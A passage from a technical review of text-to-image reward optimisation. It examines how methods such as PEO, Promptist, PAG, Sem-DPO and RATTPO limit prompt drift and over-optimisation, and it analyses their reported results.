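| Angle from the original | Cosine | Cost in the objective | Aesthetic points needed to offset it |
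|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 20° | 0.940 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 37° | 0.799 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 60° | 0.500 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Whether 20 degrees is a large change depends on how close together the embeddings of different prompts lie. The cosine starts at its maximum, where its gradient is zero, so the preservation term has no effect on the first of the ten steps.

A cosine also ignores length, so doubling the length of the new embedding changes neither cosine. Yet Deckers and colleagues found that abnormal lengths corrupt images. Margaryan and colleagues got corrupted images when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, even with all three weights set to 1.

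### What the PEO experiments measured

In the most direct test of the preservation term, an ablation, the researchers removed terms from the objective and compared the results on 150 prompts of up to eight words. The first row comes from a companion test on the same kind of sample.

| Objective | Aesthetic score/10 | HPSv2 | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
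| Aesthetic score only | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Aesthetic + image match | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Aesthetic + preservation | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Adding the preservation term to the aesthetic score changed none of the figures. The only improvement was in HPSv2, which rose from 0.26 to 0.27 when all three terms were present. Because of rounding, the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.02. In a separate search over the weights, also on 150 short prompts, the standard weights gave an HPSv2 score of 0.28, so the full method's score varies by about as much as the claimed improvement. CLIP similarity was 0.27 for all nine combinations of weights in that search.

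The table shows no drift even when the aesthetic score was the only term, so the preservation term had no measured harm to prevent. The term could still be useful, because these averages can hide rare failures. If one image in 20 lost its subject and its CLIP similarity fell by 0.08, the average would fall by only 0.004, which rounding could easily hide.

The evidence for it therefore consists of example images. With the aesthetic score alone, the picture for "photo of avatar aang" no longer showed Aang, a character from an animated series, but it did with all three terms. Margaryan and colleagues also suggest that the term helped their method keep Harry Potter recognisable as a university professor. Such examples show a kind of failure that an average can hide, but not how often it happens or how often the term prevents it.

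In their user study, ten annotators compared images generated from 100 prompts by ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5, PEO and Promptist, a rival method that rewrites the prompt's text. PEO led the ordinary generator by at least 11 percentage points and Promptist by almost 10. But the study didn't include PEO without the preservation term, so we can't tell from it what the term contributed. The annotators also considered looks and fidelity together, so some may have preferred PEO's images only because they were prettier.

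### Ten steps are weak pressure

PEO typically raised the aesthetic score by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, while the DDPO run that ended up producing much the same picture for every animal had raised it by about four. On the original COCO captions, which describe photographs, the reported score was lower with PEO than without it (0.59 against 0.64), though this may be a misprint.

Margaryan and colleagues found that PEO often failed to improve images that already scored above 6.5. They suggest that Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't produce images that score above some limit. *IPGO* (Ye, Wedel and Zhang, 2025) provides evidence against this explanation. Its method leaves the same generator frozen and adds trainable vectors before and after the prompt's embedding. Training one set of vectors on batches of prompts gave an average aesthetic score of 7.6. PEO's limit is therefore more likely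 to come from its short search, which would also explain why it shows so little drift.

IPGO has a proximity penalty of its own:

penalty = 0.001 × ‖average of all vectors − average of the original vectors‖²

Penalising changes in the average only loosely constrains the individual vectors. If one added vector is the original average plus some change and another is it minus the same change, the penalty is zero, however large the change. The penalty's weight is also small, so moving the average by a distance of 10 gives a penalty of 0.1, which a gain of a tenth of an aesthetic point would offset.

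Ye and colleagues show the penalty failing on the prompt "cat". They added 30 vectors on each side, instead of the usual ten, and optimised the aesthetic score. The first images showed a cat, but later ones showed a person, and then a different person. They blame the large number of added vectors and recommend fewer for short prompts.

This is one deliberately extreme example, but it shows that a penalty can be active throughout a run and still fail to preserve the only thing the user asked for. The tests of the constraints used CLIP similarity as both the reward and the measure of success, so they don't show how much the penalty reduces drift under an aesthetic reward.

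### The same distance in different directions

A hard limit on how far the embedding can move avoids the problem of choosing a penalty weight. *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents DATE, a method that changes the embedding while the image is forming. At chosen denoising steps, DATE estimates the finished image, scores it and moves the embedding a distance of 0.5 in the direction that raises the score fastest.

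By default, each move starts from the previous embedding rather than from the original. Five moves could take the embedding a distance of 2.5 from the original if they all pointed the same way, or about 1.1 if they were all at right angles to each other. To limit this drift, the researchers add a penalty on the distance from the original embedding.

They tested the method with four rewards on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 5,000 COCO captions and updating the embedding at 5 of the 50 steps.

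| Reward | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.38 | 0.3204 | 0.213 | 21.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.58 | 0.3169 | 0.191 | 21.46 |
| CLIP similarity | 5.35 | 0.3237 | 0.236 | 21.53 |
| ImageReward | 5.40 | 0.3224 | 0.479 | 21.53 |
| PickScore | 5.42 | 0.3225 | 0.275 | 21.93 |

When the aesthetic score was the reward, all three scores that consider the prompt fell, even though the embedding stayed within its limits. All three rose with any of the other rewards. In another test, when Na and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, CLIP similarity and ImageReward barely changed.

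The direction of the move evidently mattered more than its length, so what happens inside a distance limit depends mostly on the reward.

The drops in CLIP similarity under the aesthetic reward are small, and added detail can also cause such drops. Still, they came with an aesthetic gain of only 0.2 points. A drop of 0.0035 would often disappear in a table rounded to two decimals, as PEO's tables are. Na and colleagues did not run the aesthetic reward without the limits, so the size of the drop the limits prevented is unknown.

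### How to test the preservation term

Testing whether the preservation term limits over-optimisation would require optimising much harder for the aesthetic score. Researchers could run PEO for several hundred steps with preservation weights from zero to well above 0.5, using the same prompts and starting noise, and save images throughout each run.

They would then need to compare images with equal aesthetic scores, rather than images made with equal numbers of steps. If images made with the term kept more of the requested content at the same aesthetic score, that would be good evidence that the term helps. If there was no difference, stopping earlier would work just as well as adding the term.

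The prompts should specify checkable details, such as named characters, object counts, positions and unfashionable styles. Grounding DINO and ORM, which Hong and colleagues used as rewards, could serve as held-out evaluation models here because neither is part of PEO's objective. Human raters could judge whether each requested detail was present and, separately, how good the image looked.

Another run should test PEO with a second term that compares the image with the original embedding. Promptist's reward already compares the image with the user's original prompt, according to *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025). The change would give PEO a term that links the image to that prompt, although the optimiser could then exploit CLIP's errors.

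### Pulling the image toward the prompt

Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, tested a direct link between the picture and the prompt's embedding. They trained a model on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to generate each image together with its CLIP embedding z. For a prompt with CLIP text embedding z*, they used the reward

−(λ/2) × ‖z − z*‖²

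where λ sets the strength. All the image embeddings in their training data have length 1, so this quadratic pull amounts to rewarding a higher cosine between the image and the prompt. The ideal result follows the KL formula for the best trade-off, with λ in the place of 1/β. For this kind of reward, the sampler can approximate it just by shifting the noisy embedding and its noise level at each step, with no gradients and no extra runs of the network.

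They used the pull to edit 42 images. As λ increased, the edited images became more similar to the prompt according to both CLIP, which defined the reward, and SigLIP 2, a separately trained image–text model. Their agreement suggests that the pull changed what the images showed and did not only exploit CLIP's errors. But the pull was the only reward, so the test doesn't show whether it could keep an image faithful to the prompt while an aesthetic reward pushed the image away from it.

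One could test that with the same model too, because the LAION score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the CLIP embedding, and the sampler can apply both rewards at once. Karczewski and colleagues tested the aesthetic reward only on its own. At a strength of 12, it raised the LAION score from 4.71 to 5.81, while the share of images that resembled real photographs of the same class fell from 62 to 51 per cent.

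The pictures also matched their embeddings less closely. The cosine similarity between the embedding the model generated and the one CLIP computed from the finished picture fell from 0.82 without the reward to 0.72 at a strength of 10. With a reward this strong, the generated embedding alone is a less reliable guide to what is in the picture.

The strength of a quadratic pull can also be hard to set. Kandinsky 2.2 turns the prompt into an image embedding, then turns the embedding into a picture. Karczewski and colleagues used a quadratic pull to move this embedding towards that of a painting. For a picture of a fox, the embedding barely moved until the strength reached 0.045, but by 0.05 it had moved about halfway to the painting's embedding.

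They compared this with a straight-line mix of the two embeddings. At the best strength for each method, 48 per cent of the images made with the pull matched both their own prompt and their own painting better than any of the 11 alternatives, compared with 89 per cent of those made with the mix. The mix did better in this test even though all of its embeddings had lengths outside the model's usual range, compared with at most 7 per cent of the pulled ones.

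## Rewriting the prompt without losing its meaning

A system can also change the prompt's text instead of its embedding. A language model rewrites the user's prompt, the frozen generator makes an image from the rewrite, and a reward model scores the image. The user can read the rewritten prompt, but a small detail missing from a 60-word rewrite is easy to overlook.

### Training a model to rewrite

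*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) introduced Promptist, an early system of this kind built from GPT-2, a small language model. The researchers first trained it by imitation, using 90,000 prompts from Lexica, a website of generated images, where people typically describe a subject and then list modifiers such as artist names. They made plainer versions of these prompts by removing or shuffling the modifiers, or by having a larger language model rephrase the text. They then trained GPT-2 to turn the plainer versions back into the originals.

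The second stage was reinforcement learning. GPT-2 wrote new prompts, Stable Diffusion drew three images for each, and training made the rewrites with higher rewards more likely. The reward for a rewrite was

aesthetic gain + min(20 × CLIP similarity − 5.6, 0) − 0.2 × log(new/old probability of the rewrite)

The aesthetic gain is the LAION score of an image from the rewrite minus that of an image from the original prompt. The CLIP similarity compares the new image with the original prompt, so a rewrite can't raise it just by producing an image that matches the rewrite. The last term is a KL penalty for moving away from GPT-2 as it was after the imitation stage. That model had already learned to add modifiers, so the penalty doesn't keep the rewrite near the user's words.

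Hao and colleagues measured both scores on prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users.

| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity to the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Elaborated by a person | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| After imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Similarity fell during imitation and recovered slightly during reinforcement learning, so pursuing the reward was not what caused most of the loss.

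### What a loss of relevance costs

The relevance term is zero when CLIP similarity is 0.28 or higher, because 20 × 0.28 = 5.6. Below that, each drop of 0.01 in similarity lowers the term by 0.2 points. A fall from 0.28 to 0.23 therefore lowers it by 1 point, which a one-point gain in the aesthetic score offsets.

Promptist's average similarity of 0.26 corresponds to a penalty of 0.4, while its aesthetic score was 0.79 higher than that of the users' own prompts. By this rough calculation, the rewrites came out about 0.4 points ahead even though their images matched the prompts less well.

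The cap at 0.28 also means that an image's similarity can fall from 0.33 to 0.28 without penalty. Yet many images from unchanged prompts are already penalised. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, unchanged COCO captions had an average reward of −0.35. Their aesthetic gain is zero on average, so their similarity must have been about 0.018 below the threshold on average. The term compares each image with a fixed threshold, regardless of how well the user's own prompt would have done.

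Hao and colleagues consider images with a similarity of about 0.26 relevant enough. That may be right, but their human evaluation can't confirm it, because the annotators ranked images by preference and did not check them separately against the prompt. Hao and colleagues also noticed that very long rewrites sometimes gave "aesthetically pleasing but misleading results", especially when the original prompt was only a short label. They therefore varied the maximum length between 15 and 75 tokens during training so that the model would not explore only long rewrites.

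### More varied rewrites at the same price

Promptist tends to add similar endings to different prompts. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts* compared it with a simple rule that kept the user's own words and appended Promptist's most common endings, such as "highly detailed, digital painting, artstation". The rule got a higher reward than Promptist on COCO captions (0.75 against 0.65) and on very short prompts written by ChatGPT (0.82 against 0.76), and a slightly lower one on the other two sets of prompts.

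The paper's alternative, PAG, uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. This is a way of training a model to produce each output in proportion to its reward, so that good but less than perfect outputs also appear. PAG aims for

probability of a rewrite ∝ probability after imitation × exp(reward/0.05)

This is the formula for the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, with β = 0.05. The reward has the same aesthetic and relevance terms as Promptist's, so one aesthetic point still offsets a loss of 0.05 in similarity below the threshold. Because β is small, a gain of a tenth of an aesthetic point makes a rewrite 7.4 times as likely relative to the others.

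PAG produced more varied rewrites than Promptist. The average distance between rewrites of the same COCO caption was 0.32 for PAG and 0.07 for Promptist, and PAG also had a higher reward (0.88 against 0.65). It added adjectives and descriptions to the body of the prompt instead of only adding text at the end. This can help a vague prompt, but it gives the model more opportunities to alter what the user wrote.

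### A gate instead of a price

With a hard gate, an image that matches the prompt too poorly gets no reward, however attractive it is. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, tried two such rewards. In the simpler one, an image scores 1 if its CLIP similarity to the original prompt is above 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The other reward, for images that pass the same gate, is

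exp(aesthetic gain) × CLIP similarity

Above the gate, this second reward lets a small aesthetic gain offset a loss of relevance. The table shows how many aesthetic points would offset a drop in similarity from 0.28.

| CLIP similarity falls to | Promptist's reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.21 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| 0.19 | 1.8 | No amount is enough |

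To get varied images as well as high rewards, Shekhawat and colleagues trained small language models with ordinary GRPO and with a version that first divides each image's reward by a measure of how many similar images are in its group. The next table shows results for the language model Qwen3-0.6B on COCO captions. The Vendi score is roughly the number of clearly different images made for one prompt.

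| Training | Reward | Vendi score | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompts) | – | 8.60 | 0.27 |
| GRPO | Gate only | 9.47 | 0.26 |
| GRPO with variety scaling | Gate only | 20.13 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | Gate and aesthetics | 8.76 | 0.24 |
| GRPO with variety scaling | Gate and aesthetics | 13.04 | 0.24 |

In the first two GRPO rows, the gate is the only reward, so every image that passes scores 1. When a whole group passes, all the advantages are zero and ordinary GRPO has no reward signal to learn from. Variety scaling makes the rewards differ again by giving more to images that are unlike the others in the group. An image can become less like the others by moving away from the prompt, which doesn't reduce its reward until similarity falls to 0.2.

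With variety scaling, similarity ended between 0.21 and 0.24 across both language models and both sets of test prompts. Other runs with different scaling settings showed the same trade-off, with similarity falling from 0.26 to 0.23 as the Vendi score rose from 10.0 to 19.8. Shekhawat and colleagues still consider the images faithful, and some of the fall could come from added detail. But 0.2 is a lenient threshold. In the noise-optimisation experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the method that drew an attractive picture without the requested fly averaged 0.23, though the two studies may have used different versions of CLIP.

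A gate raised to 0.27, the average for images from the users' own prompts, would probably reject about half of those images. If every image in a group failed, they would all score zero and GRPO would again learn nothing from the group.

### Learning less from pairs that drift

Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, put the safeguard in the training data instead of the reward. They start from DPO, which learns from pairs of rewrites for the same prompt. In each pair, ImageReward had scored the image from one rewrite, the winner, above the image from the other. Training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Sem-DPO multiplies each pair's loss by

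exp(−α × distance)

where the distance is 1 minus the cosine between the embeddings of the original prompt and the winning rewrite. With α = 8, the setting in the main experiments, a winner at a distance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.45, and one at 0.3 gets 0.09.

This weighting only weakens the model's pull towards a winner that has drifted from its original prompt, whereas a penalty would push the model away from it. If every winner were equally far from its original prompt, all the weights would be the same, and the loss would shrink by a constant factor without its minimum moving.

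Tests of the method used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 200 prompts from each of three collections. The results are for a rewriter based on Qwen-1.5B.

| Prompts | COCO: CLIP | COCO: HPSv2.1 | DiffusionDB: CLIP | DiffusionDB: HPSv2.1 | Lexica: CLIP | Lexica: HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2599 | 0.2572 | 0.2600 | 0.2171 | 0.2679 | 0.2224 |
| Imitation only | 0.2359 | 0.2247 | 0.2368 | 0.2140 | 0.2417 | 0.2174 |
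| DPO | 0.2559 | 0.2498 | 0.2476 | 0.2162 | 0.2553 | 0.2232 |
| Sem-DPO | 0.2618 | 0.2749 | 0.2629 | 0.2314 | 0.2734 | 0.2371 |

According to the paper's abstract, Sem-DPO's CLIP similarity is 8 to 12 per cent higher than DPO's. The paper's results show gains of 2.3, 6.2 and 7.1 per cent with a Qwen rewriter, and 9.8, 4.3 and 7.7 per cent with one based on GPT-2. Only one of the six gains falls within the stated range, and the average is about 6 per cent.

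The improvement is still consistent. With Qwen, plain DPO scored below the human prompts on CLIP similarity in all three collections, while Sem-DPO scored slightly above them. With GPT-2, Sem-DPO beat the human prompts on COCO but remained below them on DiffusionDB (0.2531 against 0.2600) and Lexica (0.2604 against 0.2679).

It is less clear that Sem-DPO corrected over-optimisation. Plain DPO with Qwen beat the human prompts on HPSv2.1 only on Lexica, and by very little. In most cases, its images matched the prompts less well and did not score higher on predicted preference. The imitation-only model had the lowest CLIP similarity everywhere. If DPO started from that model, as is usual, preference training recovered some of the lost fidelity, much as reinforcement learning did in Promptist.

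Sem-DPO also raised HPSv2.1 scores on every collection, so protecting meaning doesn't seem to have lowered preference scores. It may work partly by filtering out poor training examples. Training with the same weights shuffled among the pairs could test whether it matters that the weights are tied to meaning.

The effect of α fits this reading. CLIP similarity was highest, at about 0.272, with α near 4, and fell to about 0.270 at 8 and 0.266 at 15. A very large α reduces most of the weights to almost nothing, so the model learns little from the pairs and stays near its starting point, although a stronger penalty would normally keep the rewrites closer to the original.

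### A guarantee that allows almost any image

Mohamed and colleagues also give two mathematical arguments for the method. The first compares their weights with a hard filter that keeps every pair up to some distance τ and discards the rest. They state that the two can differ by at most 1 − exp(−ατ). This is correct below the threshold, where the filter's weight is 1. Just above it, the filter's weight is 0 while Sem-DPO's is still about exp(−ατ), so they differ by about that much.

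With α = 8 and τ = 0.05, the stated limit is 0.33 but the gap just above the threshold is 0.67. The correct limit is the larger of the two expressions, which is never less than 0.5. The exponential weights may still work well in practice, but they do not closely approximate a hard filter.

The second argument is meant to limit how far the final image can drift from the original prompt. It uses the triangle inequality, which holds for any three points:

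distance(original prompt, image) ≤ distance(original prompt, rewrite) + distance(rewrite, image)

In CLIP's embedding space, the last distance is large even for a good generator, although Mohamed and colleagues assume it is small. Two vectors of length 1 are √(2 − 2 × cosine) apart, so an image and a matching prompt, which typically have a cosine of about 0.26, are about 1.22 apart. Vectors at right angles, which have nothing in common by this measure, are only slightly further apart, at 1.41.

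Suppose the cosine between the original prompt and the rewrite is 0.9, which makes them 0.45 apart. The inequality then allows the image to be as far as 1.66 from the original prompt, which corresponds to a CLIP similarity of −0.38. Even badly drifted images score far higher than that, so the guarantee doesn't rule them out. To guarantee a similarity of 0.2, the rewrite would need a cosine of at least 0.9988 with the original, which leaves almost no room for rewriting.

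The inequality also holds for any rewrite, whatever method produced it. Sem-DPO's training encourages a small distance between the two prompts but doesn't guarantee one, so the inequality can't prove that its rewrites stay close to the original. PEO's preservation term also encourages closeness without guaranteeing it.

### An instruction and a fixed yardstick

The simplest safeguard is to tell the language model rewriting the prompt to keep its meaning. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) does this with a method called RATTPO, which has no distance penalty and requires no training. RATTPO uses GPT-5.6 Luna to write new versions of the prompt, generates ten images from each with SDXL-Turbo, and scores the images against the user's original prompt.

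The search runs for 20 rounds of eight rewrites, starting with a round of plain paraphrases. In each later round, the language model receives the 16 best and 16 worst prompts so far, with their scores, and suggests four directions that might raise the reward. Each direction must concern something the user left open or could have described more precisely, such as the lighting. The model then writes two new prompts for each direction and is instructed to preserve the original meaning and stay under 70 words. The system returns the highest-scoring of the 160 rewrites.

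The researchers tested four rewards: ImageReward; DSG, a question-based score; LLMGrader, a vision-language model's overall mark out of 100; and ViPer, which predicts a particular user's taste. They scored the final prompts on ten images made from new starting noise. For comparison, they chose the best of 160 plain paraphrases.

| Reward | Original prompt | Best paraphrase | RATTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
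| ImageReward | 0.813 | 1.062 | 1.191 |
| DSG | 0.475 | 0.617 | 0.650 |
| LLMGrader | 86.0 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| ViPer | 0.497 | 0.592 | 0.694 |

Paraphrasing alone achieved about two-thirds of the gain on ImageReward and four-fifths of the gain on DSG. Just wording the same request in a way the generator handles better can therefore raise the reward a good deal.

The gains also carried over to other scores. The prompts that RATTPO had optimised for ImageReward raised HPSv2.1 from 0.260 to 0.279, though this is weak evidence of fidelity because both are preference models. For the prompts optimised for DSG, Kim and colleagues kept the questions but had a different model answer them. The score still rose from 0.504 to 0.635, so the search is unlikely to have merely exploited one model's mistakes.

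### Checking the rewrites for drift

Kim and colleagues then checked whether the rewrites had changed what the user asked for. They gave another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each original prompt and its final rewrite, without naming the method that produced the rewrite. The model judged whether the rewrite had changed the style, the objects shown, their attributes, their number or the relations between them. The table gives the share of 64 difficult prompts with each kind of change when DSG was the reward.

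| Method | Style | Things shown | Attributes | Number | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | 15.6% | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| Promptist | 7.8% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| EvoPrompt-DE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Best paraphrase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RATTPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One prompt described a raccoon in formal clothes with a top hat and a cane, holding a garbage bag, in the style of Van Gogh. Promptist's rewrite kept the hat, cane and style but dropped the bag. RATTPO's rewrite put the cane in one paw and included "a separate large black garbage bag".

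PAG's high figures suggest that its more varied rewrites lost some of the prompts' meaning. On a second set of prompts, with ImageReward as the reward, all the methods preserved meaning much better. Promptist changed only relations, in 4.7 per cent of cases, and PAG's highest figure was 6.3 per cent. Those prompts were only about five words long, so they had little meaning to lose.

The difference between RATTPO and Promptist probably comes more from the language model than from the search method. GPT-5.6 Luna is far more capable than GPT-2, and plain paraphrases from it also showed no drift. Promptist and PAG had been trained for a different reward. The researchers chose the best of 16 rewrites from each by DSG score but didn't retrain either model.

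None of the ablations removes the instruction to keep the meaning, so its own effect is uncertain. The closest test is EvoPrompt-DE, which uses the same language model to mix and alter earlier prompts, but with a request that doesn't mention meaning. Its prompts drifted from the original meaning in only a few cases. But its first prompts were paraphrases that the language model had written under the instruction, and the score still compared every image with the original prompt. Either could have kept later prompts close to the original meaning.

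Zero out of 64 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent, so a service that rewrites a million prompts a day could still change the meaning of tens of thousands of them.

### What the judge could not see

The judge compared only the two texts, so a rewrite could pass even if the image left out half of what it described. RATTPO's final prompts had no detected drift, but their images had an average DSG score of 0.650 out of 1, so they failed many of the questions about what the user had requested. They were still more faithful than the images from the original prompts, which scored 0.475.

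The prompts that RATTPO optimised for ImageReward kept the requested content in their text, but the study doesn't report DSG scores for their images. Images from long prompts could also lose details in a way that checking the text wouldn't reveal. A 70-word prompt can exceed CLIP's 77-token limit, so a generator that relies on a CLIP text encoder may not receive details near the end.

The judge's instructions were also lenient. Adding a compatible style or detail did not count as drift, and neither did leaving out a relation or a number, as long as the rewrite didn't contradict it. To the short prompt "A car drives on a road", Promptist added two painters' names and the words "Digital art", which makes a photograph unlikely. The judge found no style drift in any of Promptist's rewrites of the short prompts, because those prompts had not specified a style.

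### Does rewriting need an explicit penalty?

RATTPO's results suggest that a capable, frozen language model can search for higher rewards without a distance penalty and still keep the rewritten prompt faithful to the original. The method's suggested directions probably help because they concern what the user left open, so most of the search can't contradict the prompt. Freezing the language model's weights probably also helps, because the search can't train it to disregard its instructions.

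The search also tries only 160 candidates per prompt, whereas training a rewriter optimises it for the reward over many thousands of examples. Any shortcut the rewriter learns affects every later prompt. For example, the rewriter that Lim and Gandelsman trained for HPSv3 learned to drop small but important details. A trained rewriter therefore seems to need some safeguard beyond an instruction.

Scoring images against the original prompt is necessary in either case, but it is only as reliable as the reward model. In the hallway example, a rewriter that dropped "black-and-white" could have raised its HPSv3 reward even though the score compared the image with the original prompt.

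### Added detail and changed meaning

Cosine distance is symmetric, so adding detail to a prompt gives the same distance as removing that detail. If a user types "a castle in a forest" and the system adds mist, towers and evening light, the rewrite still contains everything the user requested. Reducing the longer prompt to the shorter one would lose most of the request, but Sem-DPO would give both rewrites the same weight.

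The embedding distance can also be small when the change in meaning is serious. Replacing "black-and-white" with "colour" alters one word of a long prompt, and may well move the embedding less than adding a sentence of harmless description would. A penalty strong enough to prevent the replacement could rule out most of the useful additions.

Comparing the image with the original prompt avoids part of this problem, but CLIP similarity can also fall when an image contains more than the prompt mentions. *PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewriters using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and scored every image against the user's original prompt, with CLIP similarity on one set of prompts and the question-based score TIFA on another.

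| Rewriter | CLIP similarity | TIFA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original prompts) | 0.282 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.261 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.269 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.275 | 90.3 |
| PRISM | 0.299 | 91.4 |

Three of the rewriters lowered CLIP similarity but raised TIFA by more than 11 points. The CLIP and TIFA scores come from different prompts, so they don't show that the same images became more faithful while their similarity fell, but they do make added detail a plausible explanation for the drop. Promptist's relevance term would subtract about 0.4 points for a similarity of 0.261, even if the image contained everything the user asked for.

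A one-way check suits this problem better than a distance measure. It would list what the original prompt specifies, then test whether the rewrite and the image each keep every item. It would penalise extra detail only if that detail contradicted something on the list. Kim and colleagues' judge works roughly this way on the text, and DSG does so on the image. Using both would catch details lost in the rewrite as well as those the generator left out.

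Even this check would accept additions that the user doesn't want. RATTPO rewrote "A car drives on a road" to describe a cream-coloured classic car on a sunlit Mediterranean road, with olive trees and lavender fields. This contradicts nothing in the prompt, but someone who wanted a modern car in the rain would have to ask again. Such a rewrite also reduces variety, because every image made from it will show a similar car in a similar place.

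Whether that counts as drift depends on the user. Someone with no particular car in mind may like the extra detail, but someone generating twenty images to explore an idea loses most of the variety. The system can't tell from the prompt which kind of user it has. It could show the rewrite beside the original and let the user remove additions, or produce several rewrites that fill in the gaps differently.

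## Improving the reward or stopping early instead

A proximity penalty penalises every departure from the starting point, whether the generator is adding an object it used to leave out or making the colours garish. Repairing the reward so that bad changes stop raising it is more selective. If HPSv3 scored the black-and-white hallway above the colour one, that error would not need a penalty. A simpler alternative is to stop the optimisation before the damage builds up.

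### A reward for what the others miss

After finding that none of their rewards prevented distorted objects, Hong and colleagues made a new one, ArtifactReward, from about 200 labelled images without training a network. They gave each image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and asked whether it contained unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

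An automatic search chose the wording of the question. It began with a one-line version, collected the images that the model misjudged and generated new wordings from those errors. It then kept the wordings that best separated clean images from flawed ones. One resulting version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs described earlier, with two ties. That is an accuracy of 80 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for ImageReward, the best of the existing models. ArtifactReward's true accuracy may be lower if these pairs overlap with the images used to choose the wording.

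The table shows what happened when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to their training runs. GPT-4o gave the scores, on the WISE benchmark.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
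| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| All three | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Each extra reward mainly reduced the failure it was designed to measure. ArtifactReward made the images much more realistic but lowered their aesthetic scores, a drop the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour. It barely improved consistency with the prompt. On the 7B generator, adding it to HPS raised consistency only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the untuned generator's level, whereas adding the object detector raised it to 0.478.

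ArtifactReward's question to Qwen doesn't include the user's prompt, so a clean image of the wrong subject can get the top score, and an almost empty image probably can too. ArtifactReward therefore only makes sense alongside a reward that checks the content.

### Why several rewards help only in part

Developers usually combine rewards in a weighted sum, so better looks can still offset a worse match to the prompt. Combining rewards also can't correct an error they all share.

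Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards and counted how many images beat the original generator's on all of them. The rewards were CLIP similarity, HPS and two scores from their own earlier work: ICT, which measures how much of the text an image shows, and HP, a preference score.

The best of the four weightings raised HPS for 86 per cent of images but improved all four scores for only 13.4 per cent. Training on HP alone improved all four for 13.7 per cent. The weighted sum did better than the 6.25 per cent expected if each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, but its high HPS win rate is a misleading measure of overall improvement.

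### Comparing images instead of scoring them

*Pref-GRPO* uses an image's win rate as its reward, meaning the share of pairwise comparisons it wins against the other images in its group. The paper argues that when two images are close in quality, choosing the better one is usually more reliable than giving each a well-calibrated score.

Using win rates limits the influence of extreme scores. In a group of 24 images, ordinary GRPO can give a single image with a hugely inflated score an advantage of 4.8. With win rates, an image that beats all the others gets an advantage of about 1.7 if the others fall into a clear order.

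Win rates don't necessarily stop GRPO from exaggerating trivial differences, though. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The usual group formula turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however slight the differences between the images. The method helps if the judge's choices between near-identical images are inconsistent enough to cancel out over many updates. A judge that always picks the brighter image would keep pushing the generator towards brighter colours.

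An older idea is to adjust a reward for the reward model's confidence in it, as in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024). One way to estimate confidence is to score the same image against prompts with slightly different meanings. Suppose the prompt asks for three aeroplanes. An attractive image with the wrong number scores 5.0 for that prompt and 4.9 for "four aeroplanes", while a plain but correct image scores 3.0 and 1.0. The ordinary score favours the attractive image. But if a softmax turns each pair of scores into shares, the right prompt's share is 52 per cent for the attractive image and 88 per cent for the correct one.

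This comparison cancels any part of the score that depends only on how the image looks. It could correct the hallway error if HPSv3 responds to the words "black-and-white" but gives them too little weight, but not if it hardly responds to them at all.

### Flattening sharp peaks

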